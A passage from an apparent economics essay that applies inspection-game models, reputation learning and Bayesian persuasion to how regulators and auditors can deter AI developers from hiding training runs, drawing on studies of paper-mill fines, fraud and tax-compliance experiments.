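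This eliminates the equilibrium in which all auditors investigate at a belief of 0.5, because that equilibrium depends on the developer taking an unexpected silence as a sign of weakness. If silence is just a slip, the belief stays at 0.5 and the developer complies, so a weak auditor would rather stay silent and get 3 than investigate and get 1. The equilibrium in which nobody investigates survives. This result is open to doubt, because a weak auditor saves 2 by staying silent and a competent one saves only 1, which gives the developer some grounds for suspecting that a silent auditor is weak.

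The equilibrium in which all auditors stay silent also survives when the developer's belief is 0.2. A surprise inquiry leaves that belief at 0.2 and the developer still ready to conceal, so no auditor gains by making one. As in the log-check example, the intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium when an investigation costs weak auditors 4. Güth and Pethig also apply uniform perfectness only to equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody randomises. In the example, that restriction would exclude the equilibrium where weak auditors bluff 37.5 per cent of the time.

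In their own game, uniform perfectness rules out some equilibria but leaves more than one, so they use tools from selection theory to reach unique solutions. They first solve the game's cells, which are groups of players whose best choices do not depend on anyone outside the group. Cell and truncation consistency require the solution of the whole game to agree with the solutions of such separable parts. Payoff dominance then favours an equilibrium that leaves all the players better off. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure which one the others have in mind. When two players have two options each, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone.

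We can apply these ideas to the case where investigating subtracts 4 from a weak auditor's payoff. The weak auditor forms a cell by itself, because silence is its best choice whatever anyone else does. If the developer initially believes the auditor is competent with probability 0.5, it complies after any inquiry, since an inquiry never lowers that probability. We still have to determine whether a competent auditor investigates and how the developer responds to silence.

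- If the competent auditor investigates and the developer conceals after silence, the auditor would lose 2 by departing alone and the developer would lose 10. The product is 20.
- If the competent auditor stays silent and the developer complies, the auditor would lose 1 by departing alone and the developer would lose 5. The product is 5.

Risk dominance therefore selects the equilibrium in which the test works and half the developers conceal. Payoff dominance does not select either equilibrium, because the auditor prefers general silence while the developer prefers a working test as long as s is below 20. At a belief of 0.2, payoff dominance is enough to select the working test. With a penalty of 5, a working test gives the competent auditor 2 instead of 0 and the developer 15 instead of 10.

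So where one type of auditor would lose a lot by imitating the other, selection theory favours tests that reveal the auditor's type. This is weak evidence about what real auditors would do, because Harsanyi and Selten's theory concerns what an expert should recommend to rational players, and an auditor and a developer have no common adviser. Their expectations probably come from how auditors responded to earlier breaches. Mitzkewitz also notes that refinements fail to shrink the set of equilibria over much of the range of possible payoffs, despite the neat numerical examples in the literature.

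Economists have done little to test or extend the model. The index RePEc lists only three distinct works that cite Güth and Pethig: the doping model, a 2018 study of ship inspections in ports, and a 1997 article by Gren and Kaitala on information about supervisors' skill.

### Penalties for small breaches

The penalty needed to stop deliberate tests depends on the auditor's reputation. Suppose that only competent auditors investigate. Above the cutoff belief, a developer that does not test earns nothing, and one that tests earns 20 with probability 1 − μ and pays s with probability μ. The test stops paying when:

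s = 20 × (1 − μ) / μ

The penalty needed to deter a test violation is 20 when the developer puts the probability that its auditor is competent at 0.5, but only 5 at 0.8, because a developer that is nearly sure its auditor is competent has little chance of finding a weak one. Below the cutoff, the penalty needed is always 30, because the developer pays it in exactly the cases where an inquiry saves it from an expected loss of 30 against a competent auditor.

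These are large penalties for a late filing. If the example is in millions of dollars, a developer with a belief of 0.5 must face a $20 million penalty for a minor breach, two-thirds of what it hopes to gain from the large breach. Environmental regulators have rarely imposed such large penalties. The US Environmental Protection Agency's median administrative fine in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000 (Cohen 1998, *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*).

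A penalty can be smaller if it is automatic, because the developer pays it whether or not the auditor responds. An automatic late fee of 10 stops test violations at a belief of 0.5, and a fee of 6 is enough at a belief of 0.2. Automatic penalties work for breaches that a clerk or a computer can detect, such as missed deadlines, but not for undeclared training jobs.

An auditor's reputation also affects whether a regulator should want to stop tests. If developers believe there is a 0.5 probability that their auditor is competent, a penalty large enough to deter tests prevents 50 hidden runs in 100. At 0.2, the same policy increases hidden runs from 80 to 100, because developers who would have learned from a test that their auditor was competent now conceal without checking. Punishing small breaches harshly therefore protects a good reputation, even when the auditor does not deserve it, but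 does not repair a bad one. There is some evidence that undeserved reputations exist, since Cohen refers to work by Hammitt and Reuter, who cite survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste considerably overestimate how likely the government is to monitor them. Lightly punished tests would correct such mistakes and weaken compliance.

Improving weak auditors avoids this dilemma. Once their detection probability reaches 0.3, concealment is unprofitable whatever the developer believes about the auditor's competence, so the developer learns nothing useful from a small test violation, even if it goes unpunished.

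### The cost of imitation

When developers believe the auditor has a 0.5 probability of being competent, compliance can improve if weak auditors can easily imitate competent ones. If investigating reduces a weak auditor's payoff by less than 3, weak auditors investigate too, so developers can't tell them from competent ones and all comply. Above 3, weak auditors don't investigate, and a small test violation reveals that they are weak.

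At a belief of 0.2, compliance rises with a weak auditor's cost of investigating until that cost reaches 3. After a small breach, half the developers receive an inquiry, and the share of those who comply is the cost divided by 3. Total compliance is therefore 25 in 100 developers if the cost is 1.5, 33 if it is 2, and 48 if it is 2.9. A higher cost makes weak auditors less willing to bluff, so they keep bluffing only if developers comply with inquiries more often. Once the cost passes 3, weak auditors stop bluffing and compliance falls to 20 in 100, the share of developers with competent auditors.

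A regulator could make bluffing easier by paying for outside specialists, or harder by requiring each inquiry to include work that weak auditors struggle with, such as matching chip hours to training jobs. However, a bluff changes only what the developer expects. If 30 weak auditors send convincing letters about a late filing, each still has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the hidden run in April. Hiring specialists who stay for the main audit would raise that chance.

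A binding rule to investigate every small breach would have the same effect as universal imitation. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of commitment "leadership". At a belief of 0.5, the rule would prevent the developer from learning anything from silence. Few investigations would be needed, since developers who learn nothing from small breaches have no reason to commit them, but somebody would have to ensure that weak auditors followed the rule. At a belief of 0.2, the rule would backfire, because nobody could infer an auditor's skill from an inquiry that every auditor must send.

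### Accidents and imperfect tests

In practice, many small breaches are mistakes, whereas the auditor in the example treats each one as a possible test. Cohen describes a study by Brehm and Hamilton of firms that failed to report toxic emissions under a new US rule. They found that much of the failure came from ignorance of the rule, though they also found signs of evasion. Alexander and Cohen's work likewise suggests that many environmental violations at large listed companies come from negligence or careless employees rather than company policy.

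A competent auditor then has less reason to investigate. Suppose a share q of late filings comes from developers who will conceal the large run if they hear nothing, and the rest from developers who will comply regardless. An inquiry secures compliance, worth 3 to the auditor, only from the first group, so its expected net value is 3q − 1, which is positive only if more than a third of late filings are tests. If fewer are, competent auditors also stay silent, and the developer can no longer infer weakness from silence. It therefore acts on its existing belief that the auditor is competent, complying if that belief is 0.5 and concealing if it is 0.2. Frequent accidental late filings can thus protect an auditor's good reputation, much as bluffing does.

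If competent auditors do investigate small violations, a developer who breaks a rule by accident learns about the auditor's competence, and no penalty can prevent this. Suppose 10 developers in 100 file late by mistake, each believes there is a 0.5 probability that the auditor is competent, and all would exploit a weak auditor. Five of them hear nothing from the auditor and conceal runs. A penalty of 20 would stop every deliberate test but would not prevent those five hidden runs. It would also punish honest developers who made the same mistake and discourage them from reporting their own errors. Some regulators reduce penalties for self-reporting, but a developer could then commit a minor breach, report it for the reduced penalty, and watch what the auditor does.

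An undeclared training job is a noisier test than a late filing, because even a competent auditor may miss it. Suppose a competent auditor finds and pursues the job with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.1. If the auditor is silent, the developer's belief that the auditor is competent falls from 0.5 to 0.31, which is low enough that the developer will conceal. But some silent auditors are competent, so the value of the test before any penalty drops from 10 to 3, and a penalty of about 8.6 is enough to deter it. If the job is so small that the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05, the belief after silence is 0.42 and the developer still complies. A single breach this small is therefore no use as a test, though the developer may try several in succession.

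The developer must also be able to see whether the auditor investigated. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a model of repeated encounters between a firm and an inspector, assumes that both have a record of every audit, including those that found nothing. An AI auditor might instead examine logs it already holds without telling the developer. Suppose that in the late-filing example, the belief is 0.5 and competent auditors always investigate but keep at least two-thirds of their inquiries quiet until the large run is over. Silence then leaves the belief at 0.4 or higher, so the developer has nothing to gain from concealing. The auditor would also have to postpone any penalty, since a penalty notice reveals the inquiry.

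### Alerting the auditor

A test violation may also make the auditor more watchful. Cohen describes enforcement schemes in which a firm found breaking the rules moves into a group that faces more frequent monitoring, stricter standards or higher fines. Harrington, who analysed such schemes in 1988, called the added incentive to comply "enforcement leverage". The extra scrutiny adds little to the risk of testing, because a developer whose test draws an inquiry from a competent auditor intends to comply on the large run anyway.

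An alert matters more if it improves detection in cases where the auditor stayed silent. A regulator could keep its own list of late filers and send a second team to examine their large runs. If this raised the detection probability under a weak auditor from 0.1 to 0.2, a developer would gain 10 instead of 20 from concealment after silence, and a penalty of 10 would stop tests at a belief of 0.5.

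A competent auditor may have a motive to hide that it has noticed a small violation. If catching a major violation is worth 5 to its reputation, and it has a 0.6 chance of catching one that the developer conceals, then staying silent and waiting for the developer to conceal one has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 = 3. That is more than the 2 it gets from investigating the small violation and securing compliance. Developers who understood this could no longer treat silence as proof of a weak auditor, but the auditor would be letting unsafe runs happen in the hope of catching them.

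Competition between developers complicates the test further. Berentsen and colleagues cite Güth and Pethig's model as typical of inspection games in that it has only one inspector and one inspected party. If three developers, each with a belief of 0.5, share an auditor and hear about each other's inquiries, all three learn from one late filing. They gain as a group if the penalty is below 60, but each would prefer a rival to take the risk.

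Rivals can also help the auditor. In the doping model, an athlete who cheats always beats one who does not, so a cheat who loses knows that the winner cheated too. With suitable rewards and punishments, only such losers accuse the winner, the controller tests only winners who have been accused, and cheating becomes less common. Reports from competitors could raise detection even when an AI auditor cannot read computing logs, so a developer would gain less from discovering that the auditor is weak. These reports would be less reliable than in the doping model, because an AI developer can cheat and still lose to a competitor that followed every rule.

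## What developers learn from violations that go unpunished

Audits recur, so a developer that hides an unsafe run this year will probably face the same auditor next year. Take a developer with a belief of 0.5 that hides one large run, and an auditor that finds nothing. As after an undeclared training job that draws no response, the developer's belief falls to 0.31, which is already below the cutoff of 0.4. After a second escape the belief is 0.16. Each escape multiplies the odds that the auditor is competent by the same factor:

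(1 − p_C) / (1 − p_W) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

A clean report gives the developer information about the auditor's competence only if the developer committed a violation. If it had complied, both types of auditor would have reported nothing, and its belief that the auditor is competent would have stayed at 0.5.

Hiding the first run still loses 5 on average, so a developer that considers only this year complies, but one that looks further ahead may not. Suppose that detection ends the game and the developer values future gains as much as present ones. The running total in the table weights each payoff by the chance that the game lasts that long.

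| Hidden run | Belief beforehand | Chance of getting that far | Average payoff from hiding it | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1.00 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.65 | 4.6 | −2.0 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.49 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.40 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

The developer expects to lose 2 overall from the first violation if one further round follows, and to gain 3.7 if two do. A developer that discounts the future would still commit the first violation if it valued next year's gains at more than about 71 per cent of this year's.

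An auditor therefore needs a better reputation to deter a developer that expects to meet it again. The developer is deterred from a first violation if it believes the auditor is competent with a probability of at least 0.4 for a single round, about 0.54 for three, and 0.8 if the rounds go on indefinitely. In the three-round case, it makes no difference whether detection ends the game, because a finding in the first round raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.86, and the developer would comply from then on.

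The developer can also learn faster than once a year. If it hides three runs in the period covered by one audit, and the auditor finds or misses each one independently, a clean report moves the developer's belief straight to 0.08.

### Missed audits and the capacity trap

The discussion so far has assumed an audit every year, but a developer may also notice that no auditor has come. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* studies years without an audit. It treats an audit that finds nothing as a different event, with nearly opposite effects.

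The inspector in the model is either constrained, with few opportunities to audit, or functioning. The firm is either committed to compliance or willing to violate when that pays. Each side knows only its own type. One of the paper's numerical examples runs as follows:

1. The firm decides whether to violate. At the same time, a functioning inspector chooses high or low effort, which the firm never observes.
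2. An audit takes place or it doesn't. The chance is 2 per cent under a constrained inspector, 20 per cent under a functioning one making little effort, and 80 per cent under a functioning one making a large effort.
3. If there is an audit, it catches a violation 90 per cent of the time. Detection ends the relationship.

Both sides see whether an audit took place and whether it found anything. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught, and it values the next period half as much as the present one.

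Suppose the firm initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to be constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector fails to audit 98 per cent of the time, while even a lazy functioning one fails to audit only 80 per cent of the time, so each missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by at least 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. After seven missed audits in a row, the firm believes the inspector is constrained with a probability of at least 0.81. It then expects an audit at most 17 per cent of the time, which is low enough that it will commit a violation regardless of what it expects to happen later.

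At this point every firm not committed to compliance is violating, so a functioning inspector has good reason to work hard. In the model it makes its maximum effort and has an 80 per cent chance of auditing. This doesn't restore deterrence, because the firm sees only whether audits happen and believes there is at most a one-in-five chance that its inspector is functioning. Even a hard-working inspector fails to audit one time in five, and an eighth missed audit lowers the firm's expected audit rate to below 6 per cent, although no inspector's capacity has declined.

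An audit that misses a violation can do more damage when the firm expects a functioning inspector to work hard. If the firm had expected this from the start, a single miss would multiply the odds by 0.98/0.2, or 4.9, which is enough to start the trap in this example.

A single audit can break the pattern. If the inspector audits after the seven misses and finds nothing, the probability that it is constrained drops from 0.81 to about 0.09. If the inspector had put the chance that the firm is committed at 0.1, that estimate rises to about 0.53. The theorem then no longer determines what either side does, and further silence cannot restore this version of its conditions.

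The theorem holds in every sequential equilibrium (a refinement of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that also restricts beliefs after unexpected moves). It gives a run of missed audits long enough to guarantee the trap, provided the inspector does not already think the firm too likely to be honest, but it does not predict that such a run will occur. In the example above, the chance of seven misses is at least 43 per cent. The paper's result for patient firms and inspectors relies on a second argument, which needs much longer runs. In a similar example, the proof requires 575 consecutive missed audits at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9,892 at 0.99. The trap may well begin earlier, but the proof does not establish when.

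The result also depends on a constrained inspector auditing less often than a functioning one who makes little effort. If the two rates are equal, and the firm expects little effort, a missed audit gives the firm no evidence about whether the inspector is constrained.

Confidence falls faster when the gap between the two types' audit rates is wider. The paper compares two systems in which 75 per cent of inspectors are constrained and the average audit rate is 25 per cent when functioning inspectors work hard. In the first, constrained inspectors audit at a rate of 10 per cent and functioning inspectors at 70 per cent. In the second, the rates are 20 and 40 per cent. One missed audit reduces the expected rate to 16 per cent in the first system but only to 24 per cent in the second.

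Outsiders who know only that a firm has never been caught have a harder inference to make. Violators keep a clean record longer under constrained inspectors than under functioning ones, but honest firms keep theirs longest. In one of the paper's examples, as clean records lengthen, the share of uncaught violators with constrained inspectors rises from 98 to 99.2 per cent, yet these violators fall from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent of all uncaught firms. A long clean record is thus some evidence of honesty, even where most firms with clean records are violators.

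### Violations that grow

Developers can choose how large a violation to commit, as well as whether to commit one. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, model a company manager who inflates reported earnings under a monitor of uncertain quality. The penalty rises more than proportionally with the size of the fraud. The manager starts with small frauds, worries less about the monitor as these go undetected, and moves on to larger ones.

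The same pattern appears in a version of the running example where a violation of size x gains the developer 30x but brings a penalty of 100x² if detected. If the developer chooses the best size for the current year alone, it picks x = 0.15 divided by the probability of detection it expects. Its first violation has a size of 0.43, and the size rises to 0.59, 0.82 and 1.07 after one, two and three escapes.

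Cheynel and her co-authors studied 1,173 corrections of company accounts between 2005 and 2021 that probably involved deliberate manipulation. The largest 20 per cent of misstatements made up 92 per cent of the total amount misstated. Such a lopsided distribution could have other causes, but they report further tests that support the learning explanation.

Cheynel and colleagues also find that a higher detection intensity can increase fraud, because the manager identifies an ineffective monitor sooner. Suppose the detection probability of competent auditors in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while that of weak ones stays at 0.1. The first violation shrinks from 0.43 to 0.30. But a competent auditor would now almost certainly have caught it, so after one escape the developer's belief that the auditor is competent falls to 0.1. Expected detection is then 0.18, down from 0.25 before the improvement,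 and the second violation grows from 0.59 to 0.83. One remedy they propose is to leave frauds below a certain size undetected and punish larger ones steeply, so that the manager learns nothing from escaping with a small fraud.

*Monitoring with career concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2022) models a monitor and an agent who both don't know whether the monitor is competent. The monitor must make costly investments to maintain her ability. When misconduct goes unpunished, she, like the agent, concludes that she is probably ineffective, and eventually she stops investing. This gives the agent a second reason to misbehave, since misconduct speeds up her discouragement. In the capacity trap, by contrast, a functioning inspector knows its own type and keeps trying. An AI audit firm that has never found a well-hidden run may be closer to the discouraged monitor.

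Term limits reduce misconduct in the model because they make learning about an auditor less valuable. In the running example, suppose a new auditor arrives each year and is competent with probability 0.5, regardless of who came before. The developer then learns nothing about the next auditor from escaping the last one, so every violation loses 5 on average and the developer complies. If the believed probability of competence were 0.2, rotation would not help, because the developer would conceal under each new auditor.

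An auditor may also hold back a finding to protect its record. In *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, a two-period model by Corona and Randhawa from 2010, fraud increases over an auditor's tenure while the auditor becomes less likely to report it. An auditor who missed one fraud may stay silent about the next because reporting it would expose the earlier failure. A developer that gets away with one violation may then be less likely to be caught the next time, as well as having less confidence in the auditor's competence.

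### Deterrence after a detection

Detection has the opposite effect. In the running example, a finding in the first year raises the developer's belief that the auditor is competent to 0.86. The belief would then stay there permanently, because the auditor's type never changes and a developer that now complies gets no new evidence. Actual offenders, however, tend to return gradually to offending. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman used the term "residual deterrence" for offending that stays low after a crackdown ends, and "deterrence decay" for the gradual loss of that effect.

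A developer's belief that an auditor is competent would decay if the auditor could lose its competence. Suppose that each year a competent auditor has a 20 per cent chance of losing the staff who make it competent, and that weak auditors never improve. The developer's belief falls from 0.86 to 0.69, 0.55, 0.44 and then 0.35, so after four years a developer that considers only the current year conceals again.

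In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) derive the whole cycle from the regulator's own choices. Their regulator meets a new firm each period, earns a reward for every conviction and pays for every inspection. Firms see only the convictions. Without further assumptions, a past conviction would have no effect on offending, because a regulator that expected firms to behave would stop inspecting, as in the one-off inspection game.

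The model avoids this problem by adding a cost of restarting inspections. When the US Federal Trade Commission turned to privacy offences by large companies in the late 2000s, for example, it had to pay for a forensics laboratory and new experts. A regulator that stops inspecting must pay such costs again to resume, so after a conviction it may keep inspecting even though few firms offend. Firms know this and stay cautious. As time passes without another conviction, they grow less confident that the regulator is still inspecting, and offending rises back to its normal level.

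Start-up costs do not improve enforcement overall. Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the regulator, an inspection costs 1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Firms normally offend 10 per cent of the time if starting inspections is free, but about 27 per cent if it costs 5, because the regulator then needs a better prospect of a conviction before it will begin. Dilmé and Garrett also show that when inspections are frequent enough, reducing the start-up cost lowers the long-run average offence rate.

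Offenders may instead overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of British soldiers in the First World War, in which executions for desertion seem to have modestly reduced further desertions. There was no sign that later deserters were more likely to be shot. One test is whether convictions become more common after a conviction. If offenders were only imagining a higher risk, convictions would fall along with offending. During a six-month police crackdown in the Georgetown area, arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, so the risk of punishment had actually risen. Residents still believed the risk was higher a month after the crackdown ended.

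### Fines and the reputation of regulators

The best measurement of such effects in this literature comes from American paper mills. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how fining one mill for water pollution affected that mill and the others under the same authority. They used monthly records from 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 state and regional authorities. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations and the authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

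Shimshack and Ward's main regression covers nearly 33,000 monthly observations from 1990 to 1996. It estimates how the probability of a violation depends on fines, warnings and inspections over the previous two years, controlling for differences between mills and states, the season and industry conditions. Regulators inspect suspicious mills more often, which could make inspections appear to cause violations. To correct for this, Shimshack and Ward used the inspection rate at other mills in the same jurisdiction to predict inspections at each mill. For each fine, they then compared the state's predicted violation rate with and without it.

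A fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this came from an effect common to every mill under the authority, which alone cut the rate by about 64 per cent. Any extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year, the common effect shrank to about 27 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

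A simple comparison gives much the same answer, since violation rates were 62 per cent lower in years after a fine than in other years. Caution is still needed because only eight authorities imposed any fines, and they did not choose the timing at random. In an average month only slightly more than 2 per cent of mills were in violation, so even a large percentage reduction prevented few violations. The mills also reported their own discharges, so if a fine led them to falsify reports, compliance would appear to improve. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of falsification, however, when they compared months with and without an inspector present.

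### What carries over to AI developers

The small number of AI developers is less of an obstacle than the differences in what companies can see. The 23 authorities had an average of about nine mills each in the sample, which is close to the number of leading AI companies.

The mills reported their discharges every month, so the authority usually knew about a violation. The mills were mainly unsure whether it would fine them, and each fine was evidence that it was willing to. A developer that hides a training run is also unsure whether the auditor can find it. As with small test violations, a public fine for late test results would be evidence only of willingness to punish, while the discovery of a hidden run would also be evidence of the auditor's skill.

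Such a discovery could have a large effect if other developers heard about it. Suppose a developer with a belief of 0.2 learns that its own auditor has found a run hidden by a competitor. If it knows of no other hidden runs, its belief rises to 0.6 and it complies. If the auditor and the competitor keep the discovery private, the developer's belief stays at 0.2 and it conceals. In the paper-mill study, almost all the benefit of a fine came from the effect common to all mills, and keeping findings private would lose the part of that effect that reached the other mills.

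Publicity can also weaken deterrence. A developer that thinks ten companies were hiding runs but hears of only one discovery has reason to conclude that the auditor is weak, since a competent one would have found about six. In *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues study firms that test a regulator by misbehaving. They find that when firms can observe each other's misconduct and its punishment, a regulator that cares strongly about its reputation can face more misconduct.

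Unpunished violations are harder for AI developers to observe than punished ones. A company that has escaped detection has good reason to keep quiet, so its competitors do not learn from its success, though employees who change jobs may tell them. Developers would therefore tend to lose confidence in an auditor one company at a time, unseen by the regulator and other developers.

Infrequent audits slow learning in both directions. With one audit a year, a developer needs two years to lower its belief from 0.5 to 0.16, and by then the auditor may have new staff and better tools. The effect of a fine on the mills had faded considerably by the second year, so if auditors announce a discovery only every three or four years, developers may stop worrying well before the next one. Inspection models also assume many more rounds than AI developers are likely to have with one auditor under stable rules.

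A developer that escapes detection learns about the auditor's competence only if a competent auditor would probably have caught the violation. Brundage and colleagues expect the most limited audits to miss intentional concealment. If competent and weak auditors both miss hidden runs because they lack access, a clean report does not change the developer's belief about the auditor. The developer conceals runs anyway, because it knows from the terms of the audit that the risk of being caught is low.

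## Whether to reveal how good the auditors are

If a regulator tells developers how good their auditors are, they don't need to break rules to find out. Suppose the regulator has tested every auditor, perhaps by planting hidden runs for them to find, and knows which ones are competent. It also assigns auditors to developers, so a developer can't use published results to pick a weak one. The regulator must decide whether to publish the results.

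In the running example, a developer complies if it believes the probability that its auditor is competent is at least 0.4, and conceals otherwise. If half the auditors are competent and developers know only this, their belief is 0.5, so they all comply when the regulator reveals nothing more. If the regulator published every auditor's type, the belief would rise to 1 for half the developers, who would still comply, and fall to 0 for the other half, who would conceal.

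If a fifth of the auditors are competent, disclosing nothing about their competence deters nobody, while full disclosure deters the 20 developers in 100 who learn that their auditor is competent. The regulator can do better by publishing a list of approved auditors that includes all the competent ones and 37.5 per cent of the weak ones. Of 100 auditors, 20 competent and 30 weak ones are then on the list. A developer with an approved auditor therefore believes that the auditor has a 20/50, or 0.4, probability of being competent, which is just high enough for the developer to comply.

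| Belief before publication | What the regulator publishes | Developers in 100 who comply | Hidden runs caught | Hidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Every auditor's type | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | Nothing | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.2 | Every auditor's type | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| 0.2 | The approved list | 50 | 5 | 45 |

### Bayesian persuasion

The approved list is an instance of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence she always acquits, and if an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the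 innocent. An incriminating result then raises the probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to the one she started with. The regulator likewise splits a belief of 0.2 into 0 for half the developers and 0.4 for the other half. On the graph, this amounts to drawing a straight line from the origin to the top of the step and reading off its height at 0.2. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the resulting curve the concave closure, and it gives the most compliance that any disclosure policy can achieve:

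best compliance = μ / μ* when μ is below μ*, and 1 otherwise

Full disclosure gives compliance equal to μ. In this example, it is therefore the best policy only if the auditors are all competent or all weak, in which case there is nothing to disclose.

The result depends on the shape of the graph. If developers differ in how much they would gain from concealment, their cutoffs differ too, and compliance rises gradually instead of in a single step. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that silence is best where such a curve is concave and full disclosure is best where it is convex. Suppose most developers have so much to gain that only near-certainty deters them, and the share that complies is μ², where μ is their belief that the auditor is competent. If μ is 0.5, 25 developers in 100 comply under silence and, on average, 50 comply under full disclosure.

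The approved list also works only if the regulator commits to its rule for approving auditors. Once developers trust the list, the regulator appears to gain one more compliant developer for each weak auditor it adds. But if developers expect the regulator to approve everyone, approval leaves their belief at 0.2 and they all conceal. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases in which commitment is realistic. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, schools adopt coarse grading policies, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone.

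A regulator could borrow from the last two by registering an exam for auditors and publishing only who passed. If all the competent auditors and 37.5 per cent of the weak ones can pass, the regulator gets the right list without deceiving anyone or needing to know the detailed scores. According to a review by Kamenica (2019), full commitment leads to the same outcomes as a game in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then reveals what it likes, as long as others can verify what it reveals. Titova finds that verifiable evidence alone can achieve as much as commitment, but this is in the equilibrium that the sender prefers, and the players may end up in another one.

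The 37.5 per cent share also appeared when weak auditors bluffed after small breaches, but only 33 developers in 100 complied in that case, because weak auditors had to be indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. A regulator that controls the list does not face that constraint.

However, the best list fails if the regulator even slightly underestimates what developers gain from concealment. If they gain 35 instead of 30, their cutoff is 0.5, and an approved auditor no longer deters anyone. Compliance falls from 50 in 100 developers to zero, which is worse than under full disclosure. A regulator unsure of the gain could approve only a quarter of the weak auditors. That would raise developers' belief that an approved auditor is strong to 0.5, and 40 in 100 would comply whether the gain is 30 or 35.

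The regulator must also be the only source of information. Leaked exam scores would reduce compliance from 50 to 20, and auditors may reveal their own type, for example by ordering a log check that a weak auditor can't afford.

### Hidden capability in search and inspection games

Military research is more favourable to secrecy. Hohzaki's *A Search Game with Incomplete Information on Detective Capability of Searcher* models a target that must cross a search area without knowing how good the searcher's sensors are. In the numerical example, the target has six time steps to cross a grid of 19 hexagonal cells with two obstacles, and can choose among 294 routes. Old sensors work poorly in the cells near the obstacles, where new ones are three times as effective. The searcher knows which kind it has, but the target knows only the probability of each.

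When both kinds are equally likely, secrecy raises the average chance of detection from 21.9 to 23.0 per cent, the largest gain at any of the odds Hohzaki tried. Secrecy matters more when the target guesses wrong. A searcher with new sensors finds the target 28.0 per cent of the time if the target thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the searcher has them, compared with 23.9 per cent if the target knows. Hohzaki concludes that new sensors are more useful when the searcher pretends not to have them, but warns that this may be true only of the cases in the example.

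That advice would be bad for an auditor trying to deter developers, because a developer can decide to comply, whereas Hohzaki's target has to cross whatever the odds. In the table above, silence at a belief of 0.2 leads to the most catches of any policy, but only because every developer conceals, and it also leads to the most missed runs.

Secrecy about an auditor's methods is easier to defend. Suppose a developer can hide a run either by mislabelling it in its own computing logs or by renting chips elsewhere, and the auditor detects one method with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1. A developer that knows which is which chooses the safer method and gains 20 on average. One that has to guess faces an average detection probability of 0.4 and complies. The regulator could therefore publish an auditor's overall score while keeping its particular strengths secret. According to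 Zhao (2023), bank regulators similarly limit what they disclose about their stress-test models out of concern that disclosure would undermine the results.

Hohzaki's searcher and the auditors in the running example start with a fixed capability. In *Optimal transparency of monitoring capability* (Tan, 2023), an overseer privately decides whether to invest in the capability to detect shirking, and a worker then chooses whether to shirk. A partly informative signal about the overseer's decision is more efficient than a fully informative one, but the worker still shirks some of the time and captures the whole efficiency gain. The overseer can capture it only with private information about how the signal is generated. If the same holds for developers and regulators, vagueness about auditors' competence could make oversight more efficient overall without leaving the regulator any better off.

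Disclosure can also affect how hard an auditor tries. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023) models a regulator who decides what to reveal about a monitor who cares about her reputation. Her incentives are strongest when her reputation is neither very good nor very bad, so the regulator tries to keep it in that range by adding noise or random delays to its disclosures. Verifiable disclosure destroys her reputational incentives. The verifiable exam that would solve the regulator's commitment problem might therefore make auditors less diligent.

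### Experiments on uncertain enforcement

Economists have mainly used laboratory games about tax to test whether uncertainty deters people. Fonseca and Myles, in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, describe the best-known test, which Alm, Jackson and McKee published in 1992. Students in groups of five received a random income in each of 25 rounds and chose how much of it to declare. The tax rate was 30 per cent and the chance of an audit was 4 per cent. An audited student paid any tax owed from the previous five rounds and a fine of twice the unpaid amount.

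In other sessions, one of these three quantities was uncertain but had the same average. Students knew, for example, that the chance of an audit was equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent. The researchers ran every version twice, once with no return on tax payments and once with the group's payments doubled and shared out equally. The table shows the average percentage of income that students declared.

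| What was uncertain | No return on tax payments | Payments doubled and shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.2% | 55.7% |
| Chance of an audit | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Size of the fine | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| Tax rate | 37.0% | 39.8% |

Uncertainty about audits nearly doubled compliance when students got nothing back for their taxes. This is surprising, because only the average chance of an audit should matter to somebody who maximises expected utility. When the students shared the proceeds, however, every kind of uncertainty reduced compliance. An AI developer that complies only to avoid penalties resembles the students who got nothing back. A developer that also benefits from its rivals' compliance, because an accident at any company would damage them all, is closer to the students who shared the proceeds.

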